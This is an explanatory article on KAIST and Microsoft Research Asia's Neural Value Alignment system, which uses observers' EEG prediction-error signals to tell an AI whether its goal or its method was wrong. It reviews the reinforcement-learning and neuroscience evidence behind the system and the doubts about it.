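# Neural Value Alignment: an EEG system that tells an AI whether its goal or its method was wrong

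## What KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia built

Neural Value Alignment (NVA) is a brain–computer interface that lets an AI correct its behaviour using the brainwaves of a person watching it. Researchers at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, developed it with Microsoft Research Asia and published it in August 2026. Electrodes on the person's scalp record the brain's electrical activity while the AI carries out a task. A deep-learning model uses the recording to classify whether the AI has the wrong goal, is using a method the person did not expect, or both. The AI keeps its goal and changes its actions after a method error, and searches again for what the person wants after a goal error. The person does not have to speak, press a button or give a new command.

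The researchers recorded brainwaves from people who watched an AI perform tasks, but the gains in adaptation that they report come from simulations. Everything in this report about NVA's design, recordings and simulations comes from a KAIST release of 11 September 2026. Only the title, journal and date come from the paper itself, which is in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*. The release doesn't give the number of participants, the classification accuracy or the size of the gain in adaptation.

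### Goal–action ambiguity

An AI that works with people usually has to infer what they want from what it can observe from outside, such as speech, gestures and actions. But the same action can serve different goals. In KAIST's example, a person picking up a cup may intend to drink from it or hand it to someone else, and the movement looks the same in both cases. The same goal can also lead to different actions. A thirsty person may reach for the cup, pick up a water bottle or ask somebody else to bring a drink. The research team calls this goal–action ambiguity.

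Closer observation does not always reveal a person's goal. If someone would pick up a cup whether they meant to drink from it or pass it on, seeing them pick it up doesn't change the odds of either goal. Their next movement may reveal which it is, but a robot meant to help may already have acted. In a KAIST master's thesis on the same problem, Xu (2023) wrote that the mapping between actions and goals is not injective, which here means that different goals can lead to the same action. When they do, nobody can work out the goal from the action alone.

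The ambiguity matters most when the AI has made a mistake and needs to know what to change. Suppose a household robot brings a bottle of water and the person says "no". The person may be thirsty but have wanted the cup, in which case a robot that stops trying to bring a drink gives up a correct goal. Or the person may have wanted the cup for a guest, in which case a robot that tries another way of bringing the person water repeats its mistake. A plain "no" fits both cases, and NVA is meant to find out which correction is needed without asking.

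The system takes its name from a wider research problem, value alignment. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues define this as the task of making an agent's behaviour match human intentions and value preferences. They note that researchers often model it as a game between a human and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the standard version, only the human knows what counts as success, and the robot has to learn it from what the human does. The robot therefore faces the problem of the cup. "Value" in NVA similarly means what a person wants from the task in hand, and the system does not try to read anyone's moral principles.

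### EEG and brain–computer interfaces

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. The voltages come mostly from nerve cells near the brain's surface, and they are large enough to detect only when very many of those cells are active in sync. EEG's great advantage is that it follows changes in brain activity within milliseconds, so researchers can match a person's reaction to the moment a robot turned the wrong way.

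EEG is much worse at showing where in the brain a signal comes from. The skull and scalp spread the currents out before they reach the electrodes, so each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from a wide area, and activity deep in the brain hardly shows. A system like NVA therefore cannot check a particular brain structure for signs of an error. It has to use the signal's timing, shape and rough distribution over the head.

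The signal is also noisy. Microsoft Research's *Where AI meets neuroscience*, a profile of the NVA researcher Yansen Wang, lists eye movements and muscle activity among the sources of interference, and describes systems that often fail to carry over from one user or task to another. Dongsheng Li, who also took part in the NVA study, leads the work on AI and brain science at Microsoft Research Asia's Shanghai laboratory. He told Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in the ZDNet Korea interview *Microsoft lab: "Developing AI that cooperates with people"*, that people's brainwaves and the devices that measure them differ, so a model trained on one person's data may not work accurately on someone else.

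A brain–computer interface (BCI) turns measured brain activity into input for a computer. Some BCIs need surgery to place electrodes in or on the brain, but those that use EEG do not. Much BCI research has concerned movement. For example, a paralysed user might imagine moving a hand to make the computer move a cursor. In another KAIST master's thesis, *Prediction error decoding from EEG signals in a realistic environment*, Kim (2023) objected that movement signals carry information only about which muscles move and how, which makes them a poor guide to higher-level states such as intentions. NVA belongs to a different line of BCI research, which uses implicit feedback, meaning information about a person's judgement that comes from reactions they did not deliberately give. NVA users only watch, without issuing commands as they would in an imagined-movement system.

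In the interview with Kim Mi-jeong, Dongsheng Li said that computers detect epileptic seizures and classify stages of sleep from EEG fairly accurately, but do only a little better than guesswork at identifying a letter that a person is imagining. According to Microsoft Research, Wang's group got around part of this problem by asking participants to imagine body movements, mathematical calculations and other content that devices recognise more easily, and then having an AI translate those signals into letters. With portable equipment, the method reached 30–40% accuracy in choosing among 36 characters, compared with just under 3% for random guessing.

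NVA sorts a reaction into one of a few kinds but does not recover the thought behind it. When the classifier reports a goal error, the AI learns that its current goal is wrong but not which goal would be right, so it has to search again. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026), an article in the technology magazine New Atlas, overstates what the system does by calling it "mind-reading".

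### How an AI agent learns

The AI connected to the EEG interface is an agent, a program that acts step by step and observes what happens. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training agents by reward, uses four terms. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as the positions of a robot, a cup and a person. The *action* is what the agent does next. The *reward* is a number the agent receives afterwards, high for good outcomes and low for bad ones. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually written π(*a*|*s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

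Training changes the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. In the usual formulation it maximises the expected value of

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this sum guarantees that the rewards match what a person wants. A robot that earns its reward for bringing drinks will become good at bringing drinks, including to people who only wanted to pass somebody a cup.

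In a goal error, the agent pursues the wrong reward, so a more skilful policy would only help it reach the wrong goal sooner. In a method error, the reward is right, but the policy reaches the goal by a route the person did not expect. Drawing on research into how people learn, NVA's designers interpret a reward prediction error in the person's brain signals as the sign of a goal error, and a state prediction error as the sign of a method error.

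The simplest way to connect EEG to such an agent is to make the brain reaction part of the reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) does this with an agent that learns to manipulate objects. A decoder uses the observer's EEG to estimate the probability that the observer would regard the agent's current action as a mistake. The researchers convert this probability into a single score and combine it with the ordinary task reward, which is sparse and so gives the agent little guidance along the way. This discourages actions that looked wrong to the observer. But like the plain "no" to the household robot, a single score for "mistake" does not separate a bad goal from a bad method. NVA separates the two and attaches a different correction to each.

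Dongsheng Li told Kim Mi-jeong that the BCI estimates the person's intentions and state, while the reinforcement learning model learns how to use that information to work with the person. Li acknowledged that current BCIs do not estimate intentions with complete accuracy. The hope is that an agent that adapts to its human partner can still improve the joint work when some of the readings are wrong. This is a sensible response to a noisy signal, but the system's quality then depends on how often the readings are wrong and how well the agent copes with the errors.

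### People, funding and publication

NVA came from the laboratory of Sang Wan Lee, a professor in KAIST's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences and director of its Center for Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. Lee's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a doctorate in electrical engineering and postdoctoral work at MIT and Caltech. For some years before the Microsoft project, the laboratory had studied how human and machine learning relate. Samsung gave it nearly $1.1 million between 2016 and 2019 for an "AI-human co-evolution engine". The laboratory was also already trying to decode prediction errors from EEG. Kim's February 2023 thesis covered both reward and state prediction errors.

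A few months later, on 7 June 2023, Lee's laboratory at KAIST announced that it had started a research project on "neural value alignment for human-robot cooperation" with support from Microsoft Research Asia. Lee lists the grant as $40,000, compared with nearly $1.8 million for a Korean government-backed award that the laboratory won the same year for other work on reinforcement learning. KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia held a joint workshop in Daejeon in November 2023.

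Xu's thesis, supervised by Lee, followed in August 2023 and looks like the direct forerunner of the published system. Xu proposed that the two prediction errors could support alignment at the level of actions and of goals, and designed three games in which a robot moves through a grid while a person evaluates it. The thesis also included simulations of human–robot collaboration and an EEG decoder fast enough to use during a task. But the journal paper came three years later, and KAIST's release does not establish that the 2026 experiments used the same games, participants or decoder.

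In February 2025 the KAIST laboratory reported that RLDM, a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making, had accepted an abstract on decoding prediction errors from the cortex for "flexible value alignment". The full paper, *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity*, appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026. Xin Xu, by then a doctoral student at KAIST, is its first author, and Lee led the collaboration. KAIST names Yansen Wang, Dongqi Han and Dongsheng Li among the Microsoft Research Asia researchers who took part. It says the work was funded by the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation (IITP), a South Korean agency that distributes research money from the Ministry of Science and ICT.

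The project's name also covers work that does not involve reading EEG. Myoung Hoon Ha, a postdoctoral researcher at KAIST, led the joint research proposal between Microsoft Research Asia and IITP. In *Neural Value Alignment*, a web page about the project, Ha describes its core research component as Meta-PCN, a method for training deep predictive coding networks, which are artificial neural networks whose layers learn by predicting one another's activity. Ha's group presented the method at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Meta-PCN and the EEG system both involve prediction errors, but in Meta-PCN the errors arise in an artificial network rather than a person's brain.

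KAIST's announcement of 11 September brought the EEG system to a wider public, and Microsoft Research Asia presented its work with KAIST at a research day in Microsoft's Seoul office on 20 October. Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *"From understanding brain signals to long-term memory"*, reported that the partners had developed a BCI that detects a person's error reactions to an AI's behaviour and makes the AI change course. Wang also spoke at the event about a joint study of the thinking strategies of 26 participants. Kim Mi-jeong does not connect that study with NVA, and 26 should not be mistaken for the number of people whose brainwave data the August paper used.

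## Two kinds of prediction error

NVA's two signals come from reinforcement learning, which neuroscientists use as a theory of how people learn. A prediction error is the difference between what a person expected and what happened. The reward prediction error (RPE) measures how much better or worse things turned out than the person expected. The state prediction error (SPE) measures how unlikely the new situation seemed beforehand, whether or not the person likes it.

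*The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating, illustrates both errors with a morning coffee. Getting a free doughnut with the coffee produces a positive RPE, and getting decaf by mistake produces a negative one. Finding the shop closed for maintenance produces an SPE, but the customer also goes without coffee, so it produces a negative RPE too. The same overlap is a problem for NVA, which uses the two errors to tell wrong goals from wrong methods.

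### The two formulas

Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, gives the standard formula for the reward prediction error:

RPE = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the situation a moment ago and *s*′ is the one that followed. *V*(*s*) is the value of *s*, meaning all the future reward the person expected from it, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of *s*′. The reward that arrived in between is *r*, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts what the person thought the situation was worth from what it turned out to be worth, so the result is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse.

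Because the formula includes *V*(*s*′), an RPE can occur before any reward arrives or fails to arrive. Ding's example is a dog that has learned to expect food after a sound. If a light comes before the sound, the dog starts to salivate at the light, although food has never directly followed it. Similarly, a person can be disappointed as soon as a robot turns away with their drink.

The formula for the state prediction error comes from Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*:

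SPE = 1 − *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

*T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability the person assigned to reaching situation *s*′ after action *a* in situation *s*. If they were certain that *s*′ would follow, *T* is 1 and the SPE is 0. If they thought it almost impossible, the SPE is close to 1. The formula does not include reward and the SPE is never negative, so a pleasant surprise and an unpleasant one produce the same SPE if they seemed equally unlikely.

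Suppose a robot is bringing someone a drink. The person values the drink at 1 and thinks there is an 80% chance of getting it, so the value of the situation is 0.8. The robot normally walks straight across the room, but today it goes behind the sofa. The person gave that route a probability of only 0.1, so the SPE is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The drink is still on its way and just as likely to arrive, so the RPE, with γ set to 1 for simplicity, is 0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

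The robot then reaches the person's chair but takes the drink back to the kitchen. The person has received nothing and no longer expects anything, so the RPE is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. NVA would interpret the detour as a method error and the undelivered drink as a goal error.

### Model-free and model-based learning

Each error drives a different kind of learning. In *model-free* learning, a person adjusts the value of a situation or action after each RPE:

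new *V*(*s*) = old *V*(*s*) + α × RPE

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. With α = 0.2, the lost drink lowers the value of seeing the robot approach from 0.8 to 0.64. The person learns that the robot's approach is worth less than they thought, but not why.

In *model-based* learning, a person builds a mental map of what leads to what, and uses SPEs to correct it:

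new *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = old *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + η × SPE

Here η is a second learning rate. If it is also 0.2, the detour raises the probability of the sofa route from 0.1 to 0.28. The probabilities of all the other routes shrink by a fifth, so the total stays 1. The person can then plan by imagining where each action would lead and how much reward they would find there.

Rats in mazes provided early evidence for such maps. Ding recounts Edward Tolman's finding that rats learned the best route to food faster if they had first explored the maze with no food in it. Model-free learning can't explain this, because with no rewards to expect or receive, every RPE during the exploration would have been zero and the rats would have learned nothing.

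Model-free learning takes little effort because the learner only looks up a stored value, but it adapts slowly when circumstances change. Model-based learning takes more thought but can adapt at once. For example, a person who knows a building can decide to go to the library instead of the canteen without having to try every corridor again.

### Evidence from brain imaging

Gläscher and colleagues adapted the maze experiment for people. They tested 20 students at Caltech and excluded two who did not clearly outperform random play. The students lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. fMRI locates activity much more precisely than EEG does, but it tracks changes only on a scale of seconds.

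On each trial, the student saw an abstract image and pressed a left or right button, which led to one of two other images with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A second press led to one of three final images. In the first 80 trials, the researchers told the students which buttons to press and paid no rewards, so the students could learn only which images their presses led to. During a break, the students learned that the final images were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents. They then chose freely for another 80 trials.

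On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 students picked the better button. This is only just significant on a one-tailed test, but a more detailed analysis supports it. The researchers fitted a learning model to each student's later choices, using the order in which that student had seen the unrewarded trials. When they shuffled that order 1,000 times, 99.6% of the shuffled versions explained the choices less well than the real order did. The students had evidently learned from the specific surprises they saw before they could win any money.

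A mixture of model-based and model-free learning explained the free choices better than either alone. In the best-fitting mixture, the model-based share began at about 63% and halved roughly every eight trials. The students apparently planned at first and then came to rely on what had worked before.

The two errors also matched activity in different parts of the brain. Activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, rose with the RPE but not the SPE. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, and the intraparietal sulcus, a fold towards the back, rose with the SPE but not the RPE. Most of these SPE signals were also present during the unrewarded trials. Students with a stronger SPE signal in the right intraparietal sulcus made better choices when the free trials began, with a correlation of 0.57.

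An SPE signal might only show that something has caught a person's attention. If so, activity in the same areas should also follow the size of the RPE regardless of its sign (the unsigned RPE), since unexpected gains and losses also draw attention. Gläscher and colleagues tested this and found that the SPE explained activity in the intraparietal sulcus significantly better than the unsigned RPE did. In the prefrontal cortex, the difference was weaker and passed only a looser statistical threshold. They acknowledged that their design could not definitively rule out attention.

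If people learn in both ways, something has to determine which one guides a choice. *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) studied this problem. Its first author, Sang Wan Lee, who also worked on NVA, was a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech at the time.

R&D World's *Pinpointing the brain's arbitrator* (2014) describes the task. Participants in a scanner moved through on-screen rooms that held red, yellow and blue coins. They chose left or right at two stages and kept only the coins in the last room. In each round they learned which coins they could exchange for money. Rounds in which only one colour counted favoured planning, because a room that had paid well before might now be worthless, while habit was enough when every colour counted. The researchers also changed the probabilities of getting from one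 room to another, so that a participant's mental map was sometimes out of date.

In the model that best matched the choices and brain scans, the two systems make separate predictions, and an "arbitrator" gives more control to whichever has been more reliable. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, which uses the same model, explains that the arbitrator estimates the model-based system's reliability from its history of SPEs, and the model-free system's reliability from the size of its RPEs, ignoring their sign. Lee and his co-authors located the arbitrator in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex. Its connection with the posterior putamen, an area associated with habit, changed according to which system was more reliable. They found no such change in its connections with areas involved in planning, so the arbitrator may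 work mainly by adjusting the influence of habit.

Imaging can show only that brain activity accompanies a kind of learning. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) tested for a causal role by disrupting this region. Disrupting the right side made people's choices more model-free, while disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity.

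Later scans reproduced much of this. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* again found signals for the reliability of both systems in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex. In scans of 28 people, *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* found RPE signals in the ventral striatum and SPE signals in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the insula, a region folded deep into the side of the brain.

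But the division is less clear than the first experiment suggested. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, examined whether the signal in the ventral striatum is purely model-free. Experiments of this kind rely on rare transitions. Suppose pressing the left button usually leads to room A but this time leads to room B, which has a reward. As the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains, a model-free learner would press left again, while a model-based learner would switch to the button that usually leads to room B. Daw and colleagues found that people did some of both, and that the striatal signal reflected both kinds of prediction in about the same proportions as people's choices.

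Ding also found both kinds of learning signal in the striatum, in a much larger group of participants. People can therefore have an RPE about a value they worked out by planning, as well as one they learned through habit. Another review, *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, argues that errors carried by dopamine, the chemical messenger most closely associated with reward learning, can reflect reward and also links between specific situations.

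RPE signals also occur well beyond the striatum. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans showing RPE signals in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of both humans and macaques. Other studies found SPE signals in the same broad region. RPE-related activity near the scalp is fairly good news for a system that uses EEG, which hardly detects activity in the striatum. But because the two signals overlap, the system can't tell the errors apart simply by checking which region responded.

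Brain activity can evidently contain useful information that behaviour does not show, and the macaque results give this one reason to read the brain. The animals were slow to change their choices when the rewarded option switched. Yet a classifier that used their RPE-related brain activity identified the best action 86.3% of the time, compared with about 63% by chance, and it did better than the animals around most switches. These results don't show that an EEG cap could pick up the same information from one reaction.

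### From prediction errors to goals and methods

NVA pairs RPEs with goal errors and SPEs with method errors, and the reasoning is attractive. A person's goal determines what counts as a reward, so an AI that pursues the wrong goal should make the person expect less reward. If the AI pursues the right goal in an odd way, it should surprise the person without making the outcome worse. KAIST reports that the EEG patterns differed between the two cases, and that another distinct pattern appeared when both errors occurred together.

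KAIST's *Uncovering brain's secret to stable yet flexible learning* describes other work from Lee's laboratory, an fMRI study in which the prefrontal cortex represented information about a person's goal separately from information about uncertainty. People with a clearer separation adapted better when goals changed. This offers some indirect support for the idea that the brain reacts differently to unwanted outcomes and unexpected ones. But the study concerned people's own goals, whereas NVA's users judge an AI's behaviour.

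Watching rather than acting should not prevent an RPE. Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, scanned 39 people during a task in which half the trials began with a choice and the other half only had to be watched. They found an RPE that depended only on the value of the situation, whatever action had led to it. However, the participants' own money was at stake. A person whose robot takes their drink away also loses something. Someone watching an AI play a game in a laboratory may not care much whether it reaches the right square, in which case the RPE could be weak or absent.

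The SPE is harder to transfer to an observer, because its formula takes the action as given. If a robot turns left and ends up on the left, nothing about the result is surprising. *T* is 1 and the SPE is 0, however strange it was to turn left. The example of the sofa avoided this problem by treating "bring the drink" as a single action with several possible routes. To register the turn itself as a surprise, the observer also has to predict what the robot will do:

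*P*(*s*′|*s*) = Σₐ π(*a*|*s*) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the observer gives to the robot taking action *a*. The formula multiplies this by the chance that the action leads to *s*′, and adds up the results for every possible action. Suppose the observer gives the left turn a probability of 0.1, and a left turn always leads to *s*′ while no other action does. Then *s*′ has a probability of 0.1 and the surprise is again 0.9. But the observer is surprised by another agent's decision, whereas Gläscher's students were surprised by the results of their own button presses. The brain may well handle both in the same way, but Gläscher's experiment did not test that.

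A bigger difficulty is that an AI with the wrong goal usually also acts unexpectedly. The person with the robot thought they had an 80% chance of getting the drink, so they gave a probability of 0.2 to losing it. When the robot took it away, the SPE was 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the same size as the RPE. If a reward worth 1 either arrives or doesn't, and the person values the situation at the probability of getting the reward, then losing it always produces an SPE as large as the RPE. A person can have a large RPE with hardly any SPE only if their values don't match their beliefs, which can happen when the values come from old habits.

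Gläscher and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two errors, including 80 trials without rewards. Even so, the errors had an average correlation of −0.37 once rewards began, so unlikely events tended to be worse ones. Events in a kitchen aren't designed to keep the errors separate. The joint pattern that KAIST reports is therefore very important, because in practice it may be the usual sign of a wrong goal. An AI that interpreted it as two separate mistakes could discard a good method along with the goal.

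A method that a person dislikes can also produce an RPE by lowering the reward they expect. Suppose the route behind the sofa makes the robot likely to spill the drink, and the value of the situation falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The RPE is −0.2, although the robot is still pursuing the right goal. Whether a system classifies this as a goal error depends on its RPE threshold. Sometimes the method is part of the goal, as when a parent wants the robot to bring a drink without waking the baby.

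If the robot finds a shortcut that the person had never considered, the SPE may be 0.9, as it was for the detour, but the value of the situation might rise from 0.8 to 0.9, giving an RPE of +0.1. A system that looked only at the SPE would tell the robot to stop using the better route. The positive RPE could prevent this, but only if the system can detect its sign as well as its presence. KAIST does not describe a category for pleasant surprises.

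Both errors also fade with repetition. If the robot keeps taking the drink away and the person's learning rate is 0.2, the RPE shrinks from −0.8 the first time to −0.64 the second, and to about −0.09 by the eleventh. By then the person still wants the drink as much as ever but expects to lose it, so there is little prediction error left to detect. An AI that waited for a stronger signal could mistake the fading reaction for approval. Prediction errors are therefore most useful when a mistake is new, and a system that relies on them needs to act quickly or keep a record of earlier signals.

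A classifier can work without calculating a reward or state prediction error, as long as the brain's reactions to wrong goals reliably differ from its reactions to wrong methods. The theory matters more when the task changes. If the wrong goals in the training examples were always more disappointing than the wrong methods, the classifier might learn to detect disappointment. It would then report a goal error when a robot spilled the right drink, even though the error was in the method.

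## How the two errors appear in brainwaves

NVA can work only if a wrong goal and a wrong method produce different EEG responses. The brain's response to a mistake usually measures only a few microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt), while unrelated brain activity, muscles and eyes produce larger voltages at the same time. Researchers therefore usually average many responses, and much of what they know about how errors appear in EEG comes from these averages.

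### Averaging out the noise

Experimenters repeat an event many times, such as a robot turning the wrong way, and note the exact time of each repetition. They cut the recording into short pieces (epochs), which might run from 200 milliseconds before the event to 800 milliseconds after it. They subtract the average voltage before the event from each epoch, so that slow drifts in the recording don't look like a reaction. They repair or discard epochs that contain blinks, then average the remaining epochs at each time point to get an event-related potential (ERP).

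The method works because the response is roughly the same each time and the noise is not. If the noise in one epoch has a standard deviation of σ, and the noise in different epochs is independent, then averaging *N* epochs reduces it to

σ / √*N*

Suppose the response is 5 µV high and the noise in a single epoch has a standard deviation of 20 µV, four times the size of the response. Averaging 100 epochs reduces the noise to 2 µV, which makes the response visible.

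Researchers isolate the reaction to a mistake by subtracting the average response to correct moves from the average response to wrong ones. If the robot makes 200 moves and 40 are wrong, the noise in this difference is √(400/40 + 400/160), or about 3.5 µV. This makes the 5 µV reaction hard to see in one person's data, so researchers also average over participants. An experiment like NVA's needs enough examples of each type of error it compares: goal errors, method errors and combinations of the two.

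Averaging also relies on the reaction always coming at the same delay. When a robot jumps from one square to the next, the delay can be measured from a definite instant, but when a robot arm is already moving, one person may notice the mistake early in the movement and another near the end. Averaging their reactions then produces a low, broad hump. An average can also hide how consistent the reactions were, which matters because NVA has to act on individual reactions. A 5 µV average may come from a 5 µV reaction every time, or from 10 µV half the time and nothing otherwise.

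### The sequence of responses

The feedback-related negativity (FRN) is an early sign that something has gone wrong. It is a dip in voltage after bad feedback compared with good feedback. The doctoral thesis *Neural Correlates of Reinforcement Learning* places the FRN over the centre of the head, 250 to 400 milliseconds after a reward signal. According to Grey's *One Step at a Time*, there is much evidence that this kind of feedback produces an RPE signal in simple choice tasks. The signal arises in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

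Miltner, Braun and Coles (1997) recorded the FRN in *Event-related brain potentials following incorrect feedback in a time-estimation task*. Participants pressed a button when they thought one second had passed, then saw, heard or felt a signal indicating whether they were right. The experimenters made the task harder after each success and easier after each failure, which kept the two about equally common. Bad feedback still produced a negativity with all three kinds of signal, so the response is unlikely to merely reflect a rare event or the appearance of a particular symbol.

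But most FRN experiments give feedback immediately after a single choice. A robot fetching a drink takes many steps before delivering it, and NVA needs to detect disappointment at the step where the robot turns away. Both theses cover longer tasks because researchers had studied such tasks much less.

A burst of theta waves, which repeat four to eight times a second, occurs over the front of the head at about the same time as the FRN. If the waves peak at slightly different moments on different trials, they partly cancel out in the average voltage. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the strength of the waves on each trial before averaging. Cavanagh, Frank and colleagues (2010) did so in *Frontal theta links prediction errors to behavioral adaptation in reinforcement learning*. They fitted a learning model to people's choices to estimate the RPE on every trial, and found that frontal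 theta reflected the size of both positive and negative RPEs. Frontal theta also increases when people face conflicting responses or unexpected events, so an increase could follow either a goal error or a method error.

The P300 is a positive wave that peaks about 300 milliseconds after an event, and often later. In the classic demonstration, a person listens for an occasional odd tone in a series of identical ones, and the odd tone produces a large P300. The wave grows as the event becomes rarer, so it is the obvious candidate for an SPE signal. But losing the drink was almost as surprising as the detour behind the sofa, so a response to surprise alone would be almost the same for both.

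Surprise is also different from novelty. *Neural Correlates of Reinforcement Learning* treats them as two types of SPE that drive learning before any reward arrives. If someone tells you that the robot will use a door it has never used before, its route is novel but doesn't surprise you. You would be surprised if it used a familiar door when you expected another, even though the route isn't new. At the start of an experiment, almost everything the AI does is new to the observer, so the system could easily mistake reactions to novelty for reactions to method errors.

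After the P300, the voltage may stay positive for several hundred milliseconds, which researchers often associate with continued evaluation of the event. This later period could help NVA tell the two errors apart, because an observer may notice immediately that the robot has turned but need longer to judge whether it is still bringing the drink. If so, reactions to goal and method errors would start out similar and differ only later, and a classifier that used only the first 300 milliseconds would miss the difference.

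These responses overlap in time, so each is hard to measure. If the FRN contributes −4 µV and the P300 contributes +6 µV at the same moment, the electrode records +2 µV. If a rarer event raises the P300 to +8 µV, the electrode records +4 µV, and the FRN seems to have shrunk although it has not changed.

### Making a mistake and watching one

An error-related potential is a brief change in the EEG after a person makes or sees a mistake. Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues (2017), who used these potentials as feedback on a robot's actions, list several types. A response error potential occurs when people recognise their own wrong action, and a feedback error potential occurs when they learn from a signal that they were wrong. An interaction error potential occurs when people recognise an error while working with a machine, and an observation error potential occurs when they watch another person or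 a robot make a mistake.

When someone presses the wrong button, a negative wave peaks over the front and centre of their head within about 100 milliseconds. The response is this fast because the brain has a record of the movement it ordered and doesn't have to wait for the result. An observer, who has no such record, must see the action and compare it with what should have happened. In *Modulation of activity in medial frontal and motor cortices during error observation*, van Schie, Mars and colleagues (2004) recorded people's brainwaves while they did a reaction task and while they watched someone else do it. Observers showed a similar response to errors, but it peaked roughly a quarter of a second after the other person's action.

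Ferrez and Millán (2008) asked whether people also react this way when a machine misreads their command. In *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain-Computer Interaction*, five volunteers tried to direct a robot through an interface designed to make errors sometimes. These errors produced recognisable potentials, although the volunteers had done nothing wrong.

NVA's recordings come from people who watched an AI, so the observation potential is the closest comparison. A person who relies on the AI and sees it respond to their brainwaves would be more like Ferrez and Millán's volunteers. Their reactions may differ in size or timing, so a decoder trained on spectators might need new training data.

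KAIST describes the prediction errors that NVA detects as unconscious. This is right if it means that people don't produce them deliberately, but some error responses depend on noticing the mistake. In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues, 2001), participants had to look away from a stimulus and sometimes glanced at it without realising. The early negativity was about the same whether or not they noticed the error, but the later positivity was much larger when they did. If NVA relies on late activity, it may mostly detect mistakes that the person could also have reported.

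### What NVA's recordings showed

KAIST reports different EEG patterns for goal errors and method errors, and a distinctive one when both occurred at once. Its release omits the task, the electrodes, and when and where on the scalp the patterns diverged, so readers cannot tell from it whether the difference lies in the FRN, theta, the P300 or something else.

Xu's thesis describes the laboratory's approach in more detail. It used three grid games. The first examined how SPEs relate to the robot's actions, the second examined how RPEs relate to its goals, and the third combined both errors in varying contexts. Decoding accuracy differed significantly between SPEs and RPEs, depending on the frequency band and brain region.

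This is encouraging because it suggests that the two errors leave information in different parts of the EEG. But accuracy can also differ if both errors produce the same kind of response and one is stronger. And if the SPEs come from one game and the RPEs from another, a decoder may learn to recognise the game rather than the error, using differences in the rules, the pictures and the participant's alertness. Xu's combined game is the more convincing test because both errors can occur under the same conditions.

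In the other KAIST thesis from the laboratory, Myeong Hyeon Kim thought that the usual two-stage choice task was too limited to produce realistic prediction errors, and designed a task in which the errors varied more. This variety makes the experiment more like everyday life in a kitchen, but it also makes it harder to know which feature of an event caused the brain's reaction.

The pattern for combined errors may be the sum of the other two patterns, or it may differ from that sum. Suppose that at one electrode and moment, a goal error alone changes the voltage by −4 µV and a method error alone changes it by +3 µV. If the brain handles them independently, the two together should change it by −1 µV. A classifier could then look for each error separately and report both when it finds both. If the real change is −6 µV, the errors interact, and the classifier has to learn the combination from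 examples of both errors occurring together. KAIST's word "distinctive" could describe either case.

### Worse than expected, or only surprising?

A reward prediction error (RPE) changes sign between good and bad surprises, but a state prediction error (SPE) does not. The two errors would therefore be easiest to tell apart in EEG if one of the brain's responses changed sign in the same way. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether the feedback-related negativity (FRN) is such a response.

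Holroyd and Coles (2002) proposed in *The neural basis of human error processing* that dopamine cells deep in the brain reduce their activity when an outcome is worse than expected, and that this drop causes the anterior cingulate cortex to produce the feedback-related negativity (FRN). An outcome better than expected should have the opposite effect. On this theory, the FRN would be a nearly ideal detector of goal errors.

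The rival view is that the FRN follows any important surprise, good or bad. Experiments with money alone can't easily separate the two views, because the unexpected absence of a reward is always bad news. Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) therefore added a session with physical pain, in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*. The voltage was more negative when the expected event failed to happen, whether that event was a reward or pain. A response to value should have reversed in the pain session, because people who unexpectedly escape pain are better off.

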